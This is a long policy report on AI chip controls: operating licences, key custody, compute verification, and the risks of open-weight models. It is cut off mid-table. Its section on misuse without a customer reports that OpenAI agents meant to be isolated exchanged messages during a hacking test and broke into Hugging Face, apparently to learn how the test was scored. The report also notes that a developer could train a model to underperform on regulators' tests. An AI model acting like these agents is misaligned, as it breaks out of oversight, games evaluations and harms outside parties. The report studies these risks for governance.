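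How much protection the chip needs depends on the attacker. CNAS distinguishes between settings where users have little reason to cheat, where they cheat secretly, and where they cheat openly. A large cloud company with a reputation to lose probably wouldn't break into its own chips, so a firmware licence may be enough. A company that cheats secretly has to worry about inspectors, so the chip only needs to show permanent signs of tampering. A smuggler's customer in China expects no inspections, so the chip itself has to resist the attack.

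Ansari suggests that the protection need not be perfect as long as getting around it costs more than complying. That standard makes sense for a company that could get a licence but doesn't want the trouble, though not for a buyer who is barred from getting one. A barred buyer would compare an unlocked chip with the next best source of computing power, such as renting chips abroad or buying from Huawei. If a chip costs $30,000 and unlocking it costs another $3,000, most smugglers would pay. If unlocking each chip cost $30,000, many would look elsewhere.

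Even a government with excellent laboratories would struggle to modify thousands of chips one at a time. Hiding a weakness in the design or introducing it at the factory would work better, because one change there affects every chip. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to prevent this and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with the approved design.

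Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concluded that the security features in AI chips still pose "unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges". They expect people to be able to bypass on-chip measures until research has progressed substantially, and warn that insecure chips may need replacing. They were studying how states could verify each other's compliance with a treaty, so they assumed cheats more capable than most smugglers, but an operating licence needs the same secure start-up and tamper resistance. They did find a plausible approach to each problem they identified, including openly published chip security designs that many outside experts have examined.

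Their judgement is a strong reason not to rely on operating licences in China today. It is a weaker reason not to try them in Malaysia, where inspectors can visit and a partial defence would still make smuggling slower and more expensive. CNAS recommends expanding in this way, with export rules that loosen as the chips' security improves. It also wants a public prize for finding flaws in the security hardware of current chips.

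### Limiting how many chips can work together

A related design would let a chip run freely but prevent it from joining a large cluster. In the "Fixed Set" version by Kulp and colleagues, each chip could exchange data at high speed with a particular group of approved chips, but only slowly with any others. CNAS discussed a limit of less than 1 gigabyte (GB) per second outside the group, an idea from a BIS request for public comment.

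The limit works because chips that train a model together have to exchange their changes to its weights. Suppose each group of eight chips trains its own copy of a model with 30 billion weights, and the groups combine their changes after every round. At 2 bytes per weight, each group has 60 GB of changes to send, or 7.5 GB per chip. Sending this takes 0.15 seconds at 50 GB per second, a typical speed for links between servers, but 7.5 seconds at 1 GB per second. If a round of computation lasts 5 seconds and the chips have to wait for the exchange, the slower link leaves them idle 60% of the time.

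The developer can respond by exchanging changes less often. Ansari mentions INTELLECT-1, a model that was trained across several continents on machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At that rate, the 7.5-second delay in the example would waste about 0.3 per cent of the training time. Start-ups have used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion weights.

Frontier models are much larger, and nobody knows how well these methods will work for them. A model that doesn't fit on eight chips has to pass data between groups constantly, not just at the end of a round. The limit would therefore most affect the largest models, as regulators intend, but each improvement in training over slow connections would weaken it. Ansari found no study of which speed would block frontier training without affecting weather forecasting and other scientific work. The limit also wouldn't do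 much to stop someone from running a stolen model, since a small group of chips at full speed can serve many users.

### Is an operating licence a kill switch?

At the end of July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor security risks" of its H20, a less powerful AI chip for the Chinese market. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no 'kill switches and backdoors'*, the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking them and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips have kill switches or backdoors.

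Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded in a post in English and Chinese that was also aimed at politicians in Washington. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* quotes him as calling such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He argued that a permanent hardware control would be a flaw customers couldn't fix, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Nvidia also pointed to the chips' use in medicine and aviation, where a sudden shutdown could be dangerous.

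A back door is a hidden way into a system, and CNAS rejects both back doors and secret monitoring. An operating licence needn't be hidden, because the manufacturer can publish the design and tell every buyer about it. But the parking-brake objection remains, because even a buyer who knows that someone else can stop the chip can't prevent them from doing so.

Reber's main historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. The government planned to keep a copy of each chip's key so that it could listen in with legal permission. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way for users to keep the encryption while blocking the government's access, and the project soon collapsed. This supports Reber's claim that security engineers make mistakes in systems of this kind. However, the flaw Blaze found would have helped users escape the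 control and did not let hackers attack them. The closest equivalent for a licensed chip would be a smuggler getting around the licence.

Nvidia rejected comparisons with phone-finding features, arguing that those are optional software the user controls, according to The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips*. That distinction has become harder to maintain since Nvidia made its own tracking tool compulsory for some foreign neoclouds, although the tool can't stop a chip from running.

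People accept hardware controls that work in their favour. Apple's Secure Enclave, for example, is a security module that allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems on a device, which makes the device less attractive to thieves (CNAS primer, 2024). An operating licence would also deter people from stealing chips from an honest data centre, but it would let a foreign government stop the owner's chips. A Chinese company that legally bought H200s with 5.8-day licences would need Washington's approval more than 60 times a year. China's Cyberspace Administration would probably object, since it has already summoned Nvidia to answer questions about a feature that Nvidia says doesn't exist.

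### Who would hold the key?

A thief who copied the signing key could produce unlimited licences and make the control worthless. A saboteur who destroyed every copy could do even more damage, because Petrie's hardware design builds the matching public key permanently into the circuit, so no one could ever license those chips again. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft or loss affects only part of the world's supply.

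Ordinary breakdowns are more likely. If the issuer's computers failed and chips had no spare licences, about half of the chips would stop within three days and all of them within six. Letting owners store a month's licences would protect hospitals from an outage, but would also let a smuggler use chips freely for a month.

The issuer might also misuse its power, or give in to pressure. A government could withhold licences from an ally during a trade dispute, for example. The usual answer is to divide the key among several holders. Petrie suggests that a fraction of the approved regulators, such as two-thirds, sign each licence. With five holders, the choice of how many must sign has these effects:

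| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals or lost keys that would stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Each extra required signature makes forgery harder but abusive shutdown easier, since a chip stops whenever too few holders sign. Baker and colleagues advise that any enforcement action should require approval from several parties. With this kind of licence, refusing to sign is the enforcement action, so to follow their advice, a few holders must be able to keep the chips running even if the rest refuse. Requiring three signatures out of five is a reasonable compromise if the holders are independent. If all five were agencies of one government, the arrangement would still protect against a thief, but not against abuse by that government's president.

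Sharing the key between countries would make the system more acceptable abroad, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. He adds that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants with the consent of the states concerned and can't switch them off.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for either stopping a chip or, less severely, slowing it down once its licence has expired. At the 1% speed that Kulp and colleagues proposed, 10,000 smuggled chips would do the work of 100. But a hospital's system that normally answers in two seconds would take over three minutes, so for many honest users 1% speed would be little better than a full stop, though it would give them time to save their data. Limiting the connections between chips could harm honest users less. An unlicensed chip could keep working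 at full speed within its group of eight and lose only its fast connections to the rest of the data centre. This would protect most small users while still disrupting a large training run.

### Foster's bill

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who has designed computer chips, wants Congress to require operating licences. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill requiring regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing them from starting up without a proper licence under export controls. The Chip Security Act, which he cosponsors, includes the tracking but not the block on starting up. In November 2026 he said that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. An advanced chip would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking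 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that "of course" they could implement the measures in the Chip Security Act. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm his account, which in any case concerns location checks. An operating licence is harder to engineer because a faulty licence check could stop a data centre, while a failed location check leaves the government with less information.

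Another bill proposes a kill switch for models instead of chips. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). This needs no new hardware, but it works only if the developer still controls the model and must obey American law. A switch in the chip could also work against someone running stolen weights on smuggled hardware.

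Foster's bill will have to specify who signs the licences, how long they last, and whether the requirement covers chips in the United States or only exported ones. It will also have to deal with chips already in use. Petrie suggests that owners who refuse the new firmware could lose their warranty or their favourable treatment when they apply to buy more chips. Either threat could work on a data centre in Malaysia that plans to expand, but not on the owners of chips already smuggled into China, who have no warranty to lose and could keep using the old firmware.

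## Could a chip prove what it computed without revealing the data?

An operating licence can stop a chip, but it doesn't show what the chip computed while it was running. A regulator enforcing a limit on training needs to know that, and so does a government that has agreed to the same limit with a rival. They could find out by reading everything on the machines, but the owner would then have to expose its code, its training data and weights that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps to a competitor's government. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to let an owner prove a narrow claim, such as "we trained no model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP", while keeping everything else secret.

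To prove such a claim, the owner has to show that the declared work happened as described and that it did no other large-scale work. Baker and colleagues treat these separately. The second is harder to show, because even a perfect record of one training run doesn't rule out another run in another building.

### Fingerprints of a training run

The scheme that Shavit modelled on nuclear inspections combines special firmware, record-keeping and visits by inspectors:

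1. At random moments, the firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each copy contains only part of the weights.
2. The firmware calculates a hash of the copy and stores it where the owner can't change it. A hash is a short number calculated from a file. It works like a fingerprint, since nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, and it doesn't reveal the weights.
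3. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, and full copies of the weights saved along the way.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the developer has to produce the matching weights and a training record that leads to them.
5. The inspectors test the record by repeating small parts of the training.

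The weights have to be copied at random times because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless ones just before each copy. The weights are good evidence because each chip holds millions or billions of them, and their values depend on all the earlier data and settings, so a different training run would almost never produce the same values by accident.

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original. Inspectors would instead pick a few pairs of consecutive saved copies of the model, train the earlier copy on the recorded data and compare the result with the later copy. The match can only be approximate, because tiny hardware differences make otherwise identical runs diverge.

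To protect the developer's secrets, the check would run on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer would first give the inspectors only hashes of its records. It would later load the records onto the cluster, where software would check whether they matched the hashes and complied with the rules. The inspectors would learn whether the developer had passed, but wouldn't see the records.

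### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden training run. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would do about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, slightly more than the EU's threshold. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the probability that they find at least one of the 1,000 is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

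The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that took part. If the owner could hide the same 1,000 chips among 10 million, inspectors would need about 30,000 checks for the same 95% chance. Several companies could exploit this by each contributing a few chips to a shared run. Shavit proposes treating all the owners as one and sampling from their combined stock, which takes many more inspections.

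The calculation assumes that inspectors have a complete list of chips, since they can't select a smuggled chip that isn't on it. Shavit would build the list by following each chip from the factory to its final owner. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. The calculation also assumes that the owner can't swap chips after learning which ones the inspectors chose.

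Another assumption is that every chip in the hidden run has stored a fingerprint. If chips store one every ten days on average, about 95% of them will have at least one after a 30-day run, and the chance of detection falls only slightly, to 94%. After a seven-day run, only half will have one. But finishing the same training in seven days takes more than four times as many chips, so the chance of detection rises above 99%.

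Shavit's formula accounts for these factors. If an owner has 100,000 H100s and the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors need about 770 checks a year for a 90% chance of catching a run that reaches at least twice the limit. The run has to go well past the limit because a fingerprint from before it crosses the limit doesn't prove a violation. If the limit were about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020, inspectors would need about 24,000 checks a year.

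He also estimated that enforcing the 10²⁵ limit worldwide, on 10 million chips each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 checks a year, or 232 inspectors if each could check 1,000 chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021, so the staffing is realistic for very large runs. The scheme's greatest weakness is that an inspector who finds the right chip may still accept a false explanation for its fingerprint.

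### Can a developer forge the record?

A developer that has broken the rules knows exactly how it trained the model, and it can use a great deal of compute to construct a false record that ends at the same weights. Researchers had already studied an easier problem called "proof of learning", in which a developer uses its training record to show that it, and not a thief, created a model. Other researchers then found ways to fool that test. Shavit's problem is harder, and he left a secure and efficient test for it to future work.

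He suggested several partial defences. Every run could start from random weights generated by an approved method, so that a developer couldn't present one long run as several short ones. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, which would make forgery riskier.

The most promising defence is to make the developer commit to its data and settings before training begins, by storing a hash of them on the chip. At that point the developer doesn't know which weights the firmware will copy, so it can't design a false record to match them. This is harder with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because much of the data doesn't exist until training is under way. That is a serious limitation, because frontier developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning.

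The scheme also has to deal with chips that do other work, such as climate modelling, and have no model weights to copy. Shavit would exempt some chips until inspectors can reliably recognise training. The power-based classifiers that cloud providers could use may reduce exemptions, but any exempt chip could be used to hide a training run.

### A second processor beside the chip

Much of this checking could take place inside the server, on the same sealed processor that could enforce operating licences. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call it a "guarantee processor". Its rules are software, so they can be updated, but the processor accepts a new rule only if enough of the agreed parties have signed it. Those parties could range from the chip's owner to a group of governments.

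Each guarantee processor attaches a signed "receipt" to the data it sends out, recording how much computation went into that data. The processors could combine millions of receipts into one statement that a developer used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, without revealing the exact figure.

Adding up the receipts can count the same operations twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If the first chip's processor adds the incoming total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the chips performed only 3,000 operations. To avoid this, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that each processor keep a separate count for every chip that contributed. For a million chips, the list would take only about 30 megabytes.

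A developer could also try to reset the count by stopping a run just below the limit, saving the weights outside the system and bringing them back disguised as training data for a "new" run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors approve incoming data, or that the system delay large amounts of unexplained data. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a delay of three months between runs, a developer would need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁷. Small amounts of data could enter freely as long as the processor kept a running total.

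The extra work needn't slow the chips much. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links to other chips would take about 3% of its computing power. They roughly guess that owners would normally accept a cost increase of 1% to 2%, or 5% if regulations required it.

David Dalrymple, who came up with the idea, originally imagined a device that would enforce its rules without reporting to anyone, and governments wouldn't even need to know who owned the chips. Dalrymple and his co-authors now think this is probably infeasible, at least for early versions. Nobody would have good reason to trust such a device completely before it had been in wide use, so inspectors would have to examine some of them, which requires a list of owners and locations. The design can still protect code and data, but it no longer guarantees the owners' anonymity.

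### Confidential computing, re-running and cryptographic proofs

Confidential computing is the method closest to ordinary use. It uses encryption to protect data while a program is using it, and attestation to show which software is on the machine. Companies already sell it to customers who don't want a cloud provider to see their data. Petrie and Aarne report that two start-ups, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are adapting it to show how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's version, keys built into the hardware sign a record of the software the machine loads at the start, and a temporary key signs any code and data it loads later.

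In April 2025, Nvidia's early-access version of confidential computing worked within one server but not across several, which ruled out frontier training. Engineers can work on this problem and on the weak protection against physical attack, which also limits operating licences. A more basic difficulty is that confidential computing records only the work a developer chooses to run under it, and the developer can run other work on the same chips the next day without it.

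Partial re-running, the method in Shavit's scheme, depends less on the security of the developer's own chips. It costs more, because the developer has to store many copies of the weights, each possibly terabytes in size, and some of the training has to be repeated. Both sides also have to trust the cluster that repeats the training, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order" for rival states.

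A cryptographic proof would remove the need for a trusted cluster. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs a calculation alongside the training and produces a short file. Anyone can use the file to confirm that the training followed the stated steps, without learning the data or weights. The calculation takes an enormous amount of computing. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested a system called Kaizen in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), using an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. Proving a single training step on 16 images took about 15 minutes, and checking the finished proof took 130 milliseconds.

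A frontier model is many thousands of times larger, and its training takes thousands or millions of steps. In 2023, Shavit ruled out cryptographic methods for large-scale training, and in April 2026 Ansari still ranked cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms he reviewed.

| Method | What the inspector learns | Main cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Which software and data the developer used, unless software checks the logs automatically | Low, because many chips already have the functions | In commercial use, but with limits for large-scale training in 2025 |
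| Partial re-running | Whether the training record passes the tests | Storage, repeated training and a trusted cluster | Workable in principle, but developers may be able to forge records |
| Cryptographic proof | Whether the stated claim is true | Enormous extra computation | Demonstrated on small models |
| Guarantee processor | A signed summary, such as "less than 10²⁶ FLOP" | New hardware and a sealed case | Research design with early prototype work |

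Confidential computing is the best starting point for a regulator dealing with a domestic company that has a reputation to protect. Rival governments would need something stronger, and a guarantee processor looks more practical for them than a cryptographic proof unless such proofs come to require far less computation.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Even perfect evidence about declared work does not rule out undeclared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator shows that the verified work leaves too few chip-hours for a forbidden run.

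Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s. In 30 days they provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors verify what the chips did for 6.9 million of them. At 40% of peak speed, the other 300,000 chip-hours would allow about 4 × 10²³ FLOP of hidden training. At that rate, the owner would need roughly two years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten such data centres working together could do it in about ten weeks, so a gap that looks harmless in one data centre may be too large when repeated across a country.

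A developer could widen the gap by exaggerating how long its declared work took. If it claims a job ran at 30% of peak speed when it ran at 40%, a quarter of the chip-hours it claims for the job are free for something else. Inspectors therefore need to know how efficiently a job should run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. They also suggest attaching independent sensors to measure how hard the chips are working. The 2026 experiments with a current probe on an H200 chip and the study comparing the current chips draw with their declared workloads are early tests of this approach.

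Where chips only serve finished models, limiting their connections, as in the "Fixed Set" design, could be enough, and inspectors may not need to see what the chips compute at all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips whose outside connections can carry users' text but not the traffic of a large training run. Inspectors would have to examine and monitor the equipment but wouldn't need access to any code. According to the paper, this would take only minor changes to existing technology.

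### How many years would it take?

The same paper estimates that engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. It says most of the other methods it reviews also need years of research before anyone can use them.

Petrie and Aarne outline a development project costing between $10 million and $100 million. They estimate it would take two to four years if engineers can use a firmware update or add parts to existing servers, perhaps by replacing the network card. If chip companies have to build the functions into new chips, they estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years. That is one to four years to change the designs, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace older ones in frontier development. If work started in January 2027, the firmware update or added parts would be ready between 2029 and 2031, and the new chips would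 replace older ones between late 2030 and late 2034.

Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027 because companies were planning huge data centres that might stay in service for years. A project starting now would miss that date even on the shortest estimate. The estimates also cover engineering more than diplomacy. A Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust a sealed American processor without examining the design, watching the factory and taking some finished devices apart.

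Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Their doubts about on-chip security also apply to the other two technical layers, but they think governments could set up the non-technical layers with relatively little preparation.

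Weak layers of verification can still be useful together. If three layers each have a 50% chance of catching a violation and fail independently, a cheat escapes all three only one time in eight. But one conspiracy can defeat several layers at once. For example, a secret government project staffed by a few loyal employees would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. If an agreement had to start next year, inspectors would probably rely mainly on people and site visits, with confidential computing as supporting evidence.

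### Why is purpose harder to prove than size?

Hardware can in principle count the operations a chip performs, whatever their purpose. Different kinds of work also leave different traces in the computation. Training, for example, changes the model's weights. Petrie and Aarne expect the number of connected chips and the total FLOP to be relatively easy to verify, given an accurate log of the operations. They leave checks for reinforcement learning or properly conducted safety tests to a later stage.

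The purpose of a computation depends on what people do with its results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for security flaws. The chips do the same work whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. Training data is ambiguous in the same way, since a collection of known attacks is useful to both attackers and defenders.

A regulator could test what a model can do instead of asking what it is for. Secure hardware would let the regulator run the test without seeing the weights or showing the developer the questions. But a developer could train the model to do badly on the test, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. Even an accurate result would show only what the model can do, and a model that passes every safety test may be dangerous in ways the tests didn't cover.

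Hardware could more easily show that a model runs only under certain conditions. Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting the weights so that only approved chips can use them, and only with the required safeguards switched on. A regulator could then confirm that a model like Claude Fable was running with its classifiers, without reading anyone's requests. This would show that the company hadn't removed the safeguards for a favoured customer, though it wouldn't reveal what users intended. The method wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because people could run their own copies on chips without a guarantee processor.

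## What misuse would escape these controls, and what would closing the gaps cost in openness?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on suitable chips they already own can use it without dealing with the developer, a chip seller or a cloud provider. Identity checks, export licences and on-chip mechanisms do little to stop such a user. Closing the gap would mean restricting the publication of models or the use of ordinary computers, and many people who have never misused a model depend on both.

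### Running a downloaded model

The number of chips a model needs depends mostly on its size. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also called Zhipu, built its GLM-5.4 on a model with 750 billion weights, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Compressed to half a byte per weight, which is common, a model of that size takes up 375 gigabytes. One server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for several users' work. The server's TPP is about 127,000, roughly 1% of the threshold in the November 2026 rule on renting.

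*Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

Open models are also cheap to run. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several models on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length attempt at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model didn't get as far as the others. Safeguards were only a minor obstacle. When DeepSeek's model refused one of AISI's shorter tasks, the testers asked again.

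In October 2026 Epoch AI reported a more worrying result with GLM-5.3. Firefox's developers publish a security fix in the browser's source code before users receive the update, so an attacker can read the fix and work out which flaw it repairs. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, and the victim had to click only once.

Criminals already use open models. The security company CrowdStrike found that hackers used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. It is unclear how many of those attacks would have failed without the model.

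### How long do open models take to catch up?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had put the lag at three months. Both figures come from an index that combines many tests.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in their ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, the closed model closest to it in performance had been released almost seven months earlier. AISI gave less weight to this second comparison because it had few simulated networks to test on. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

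Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed models. This is not necessarily a reversal, because GLM-5.3 matched only what closed models could do before they improved sharply in April 2026. AISI had warned that its own figures couldn't predict whether open models would make the same jump. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

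Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, at its launch, beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. But CyberGym measures only one skill among many, and safeguards on the two closed models may have lowered their scores.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity. If open models continue to lag by four to seven months, one will match it between January and April 2027. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models.

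### How fast do compute needs fall?

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, used more than 200 language-model results to estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The 95% confidence interval was about 5 to 14 months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Informal estimates of the efficiency gain in matching an already demonstrated capability go as high as 60-fold a year.

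These rates have very different consequences. The 758 H100 chips that just exceed the November 2026 limit can do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. The table shows when, at each rate, that would be enough for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Compute needed for the same capability | Time until 758 chips can train it in 90 days |
|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 6.3 years |
| Halves every 8 months | 3.6 years |
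| Falls fourfold a year | 2.7 years |
| Halves every 5 months | 2.3 years |
| Falls 60-fold a year | 11 months |

Epoch AI's data on individual models suggest that the slowest rate is too slow, at least for followers. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, used about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute but scores far higher on the index. Better training methods explain only part of this improvement, since newer models also spend more computation on each answer and some developers train on a stronger model's outputs.

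Thresholds set for frontier models don't cover these cheaper ones. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes systemic risk. At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s could do that much computation in a little over seven months, though the experiments before the final run would take extra time.

A developer could also spread training over many small sites. INTELLECT-1, which its developers trained across several continents, had only 10 billion weights and learned from about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, around a thousandth of Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5. Scattered training is therefore a poor way to reach the frontier today, but it is much better suited to adapting a downloaded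 model, which takes far less compute.

### Chips outside American control

Export licences and American on-chip controls don't apply to a chip that China designs, makes and uses at home. Chinese developers have not been able to rely on these chips alone, and the November 2026 rule is testing how much they still need Nvidia's chips.

Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad and has looked for more chips to rent in Europe. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that losing all its foreign capacity would stretch the interval between major releases from six months to a year or more, and that capacity in China couldn't make up the difference. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is also late. But Z.ai had planned to release it in the same month the rule took effect, and a source partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation, so the rule can't explain the whole delay.

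The consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. DeepSeek and Z.ai have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks switching to Chinese hardware could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. If he is right, the controls will have most effect in the next few years. They will not affect models already published.

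### Misuse without a customer

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability, some of the company's agents (AI programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring worked.

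Nobody had bought access to a model or asked for an attack on Hugging Face, so there was no customer to identify. A cloud provider would have seen a known developer running a test. Neither a location check nor a chip operating licence would have revealed a problem, because OpenAI had permission to use its chips. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

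Being able to switch off the chips would have helped only if somebody had noticed the attack in time. A development licence or rules on internal testing would address the problem more directly. They would reduce openness only slightly, because they would apply to unreleased models at a few large companies.

### Who benefits from open weights?

Researchers need a model's weights to study its inner workings or to find out whether retraining can remove its safeguards. AISI researchers use open models for some of their safety work. Researchers can also repeat an experiment on an open model years later, whereas a company may change or withdraw a hosted one.

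Open models also keep prices down. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both solved every time. Brookings adds that anyone can build a harness (the surrounding software that fits a model to a particular job) for an open model, while the developer of a closed model will build only a few.

An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) makes a similar case, stressing that organisations can keep their data and adapt models to their own needs. ComplexDiscovery reported that OpenAI and Google signed within a day, while Anthropic and Amazon did not sign. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software to people who use open models, so their number is weak evidence of a public benefit. The letter concedes that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them.

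According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. A defender with its own copy of a model doesn't have to apply for vetted access in the middle of an attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right, since Hugging Face has far more engineers than a typical hospital.

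People in poorer countries may lose the most from restrictions. A university there can download an open model even if no AI company serves its country, or if its staff lack an international payment card or an acceptable identity document. It can adapt the model to a local language and keep patients' records on its own machines. Such universities also benefit from being able to rent chips cheaply without a licence. At $5 per chip-hour, a week on eight H100s costs $6,720, so a customer check costing several thousand dollars could double the price of a small experiment.

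Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) argue in *Open-Access AI* that open weights don't bring the democratisation, innovation and accountability that supporters claim. One obstacle is the cost of hardware. Running a large model on eight chips at $30,000 each requires $240,000 of hardware, which many universities can't afford. They can rent a few chips or use a smaller model, but neither gives them what a rich laboratory has.

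### How much risk does an open model add?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or ordinary tools such as a search engine. The paper reviewed studies of misuse and found that most hadn't measured it. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at the time or to rule out restrictions later, and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

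Epoch AI's Firefox experiment now provides at least a partial answer to each of the six parts of Kapoor and colleagues' framework.

| Question | Answer for the Firefox attacks |
|---|---|
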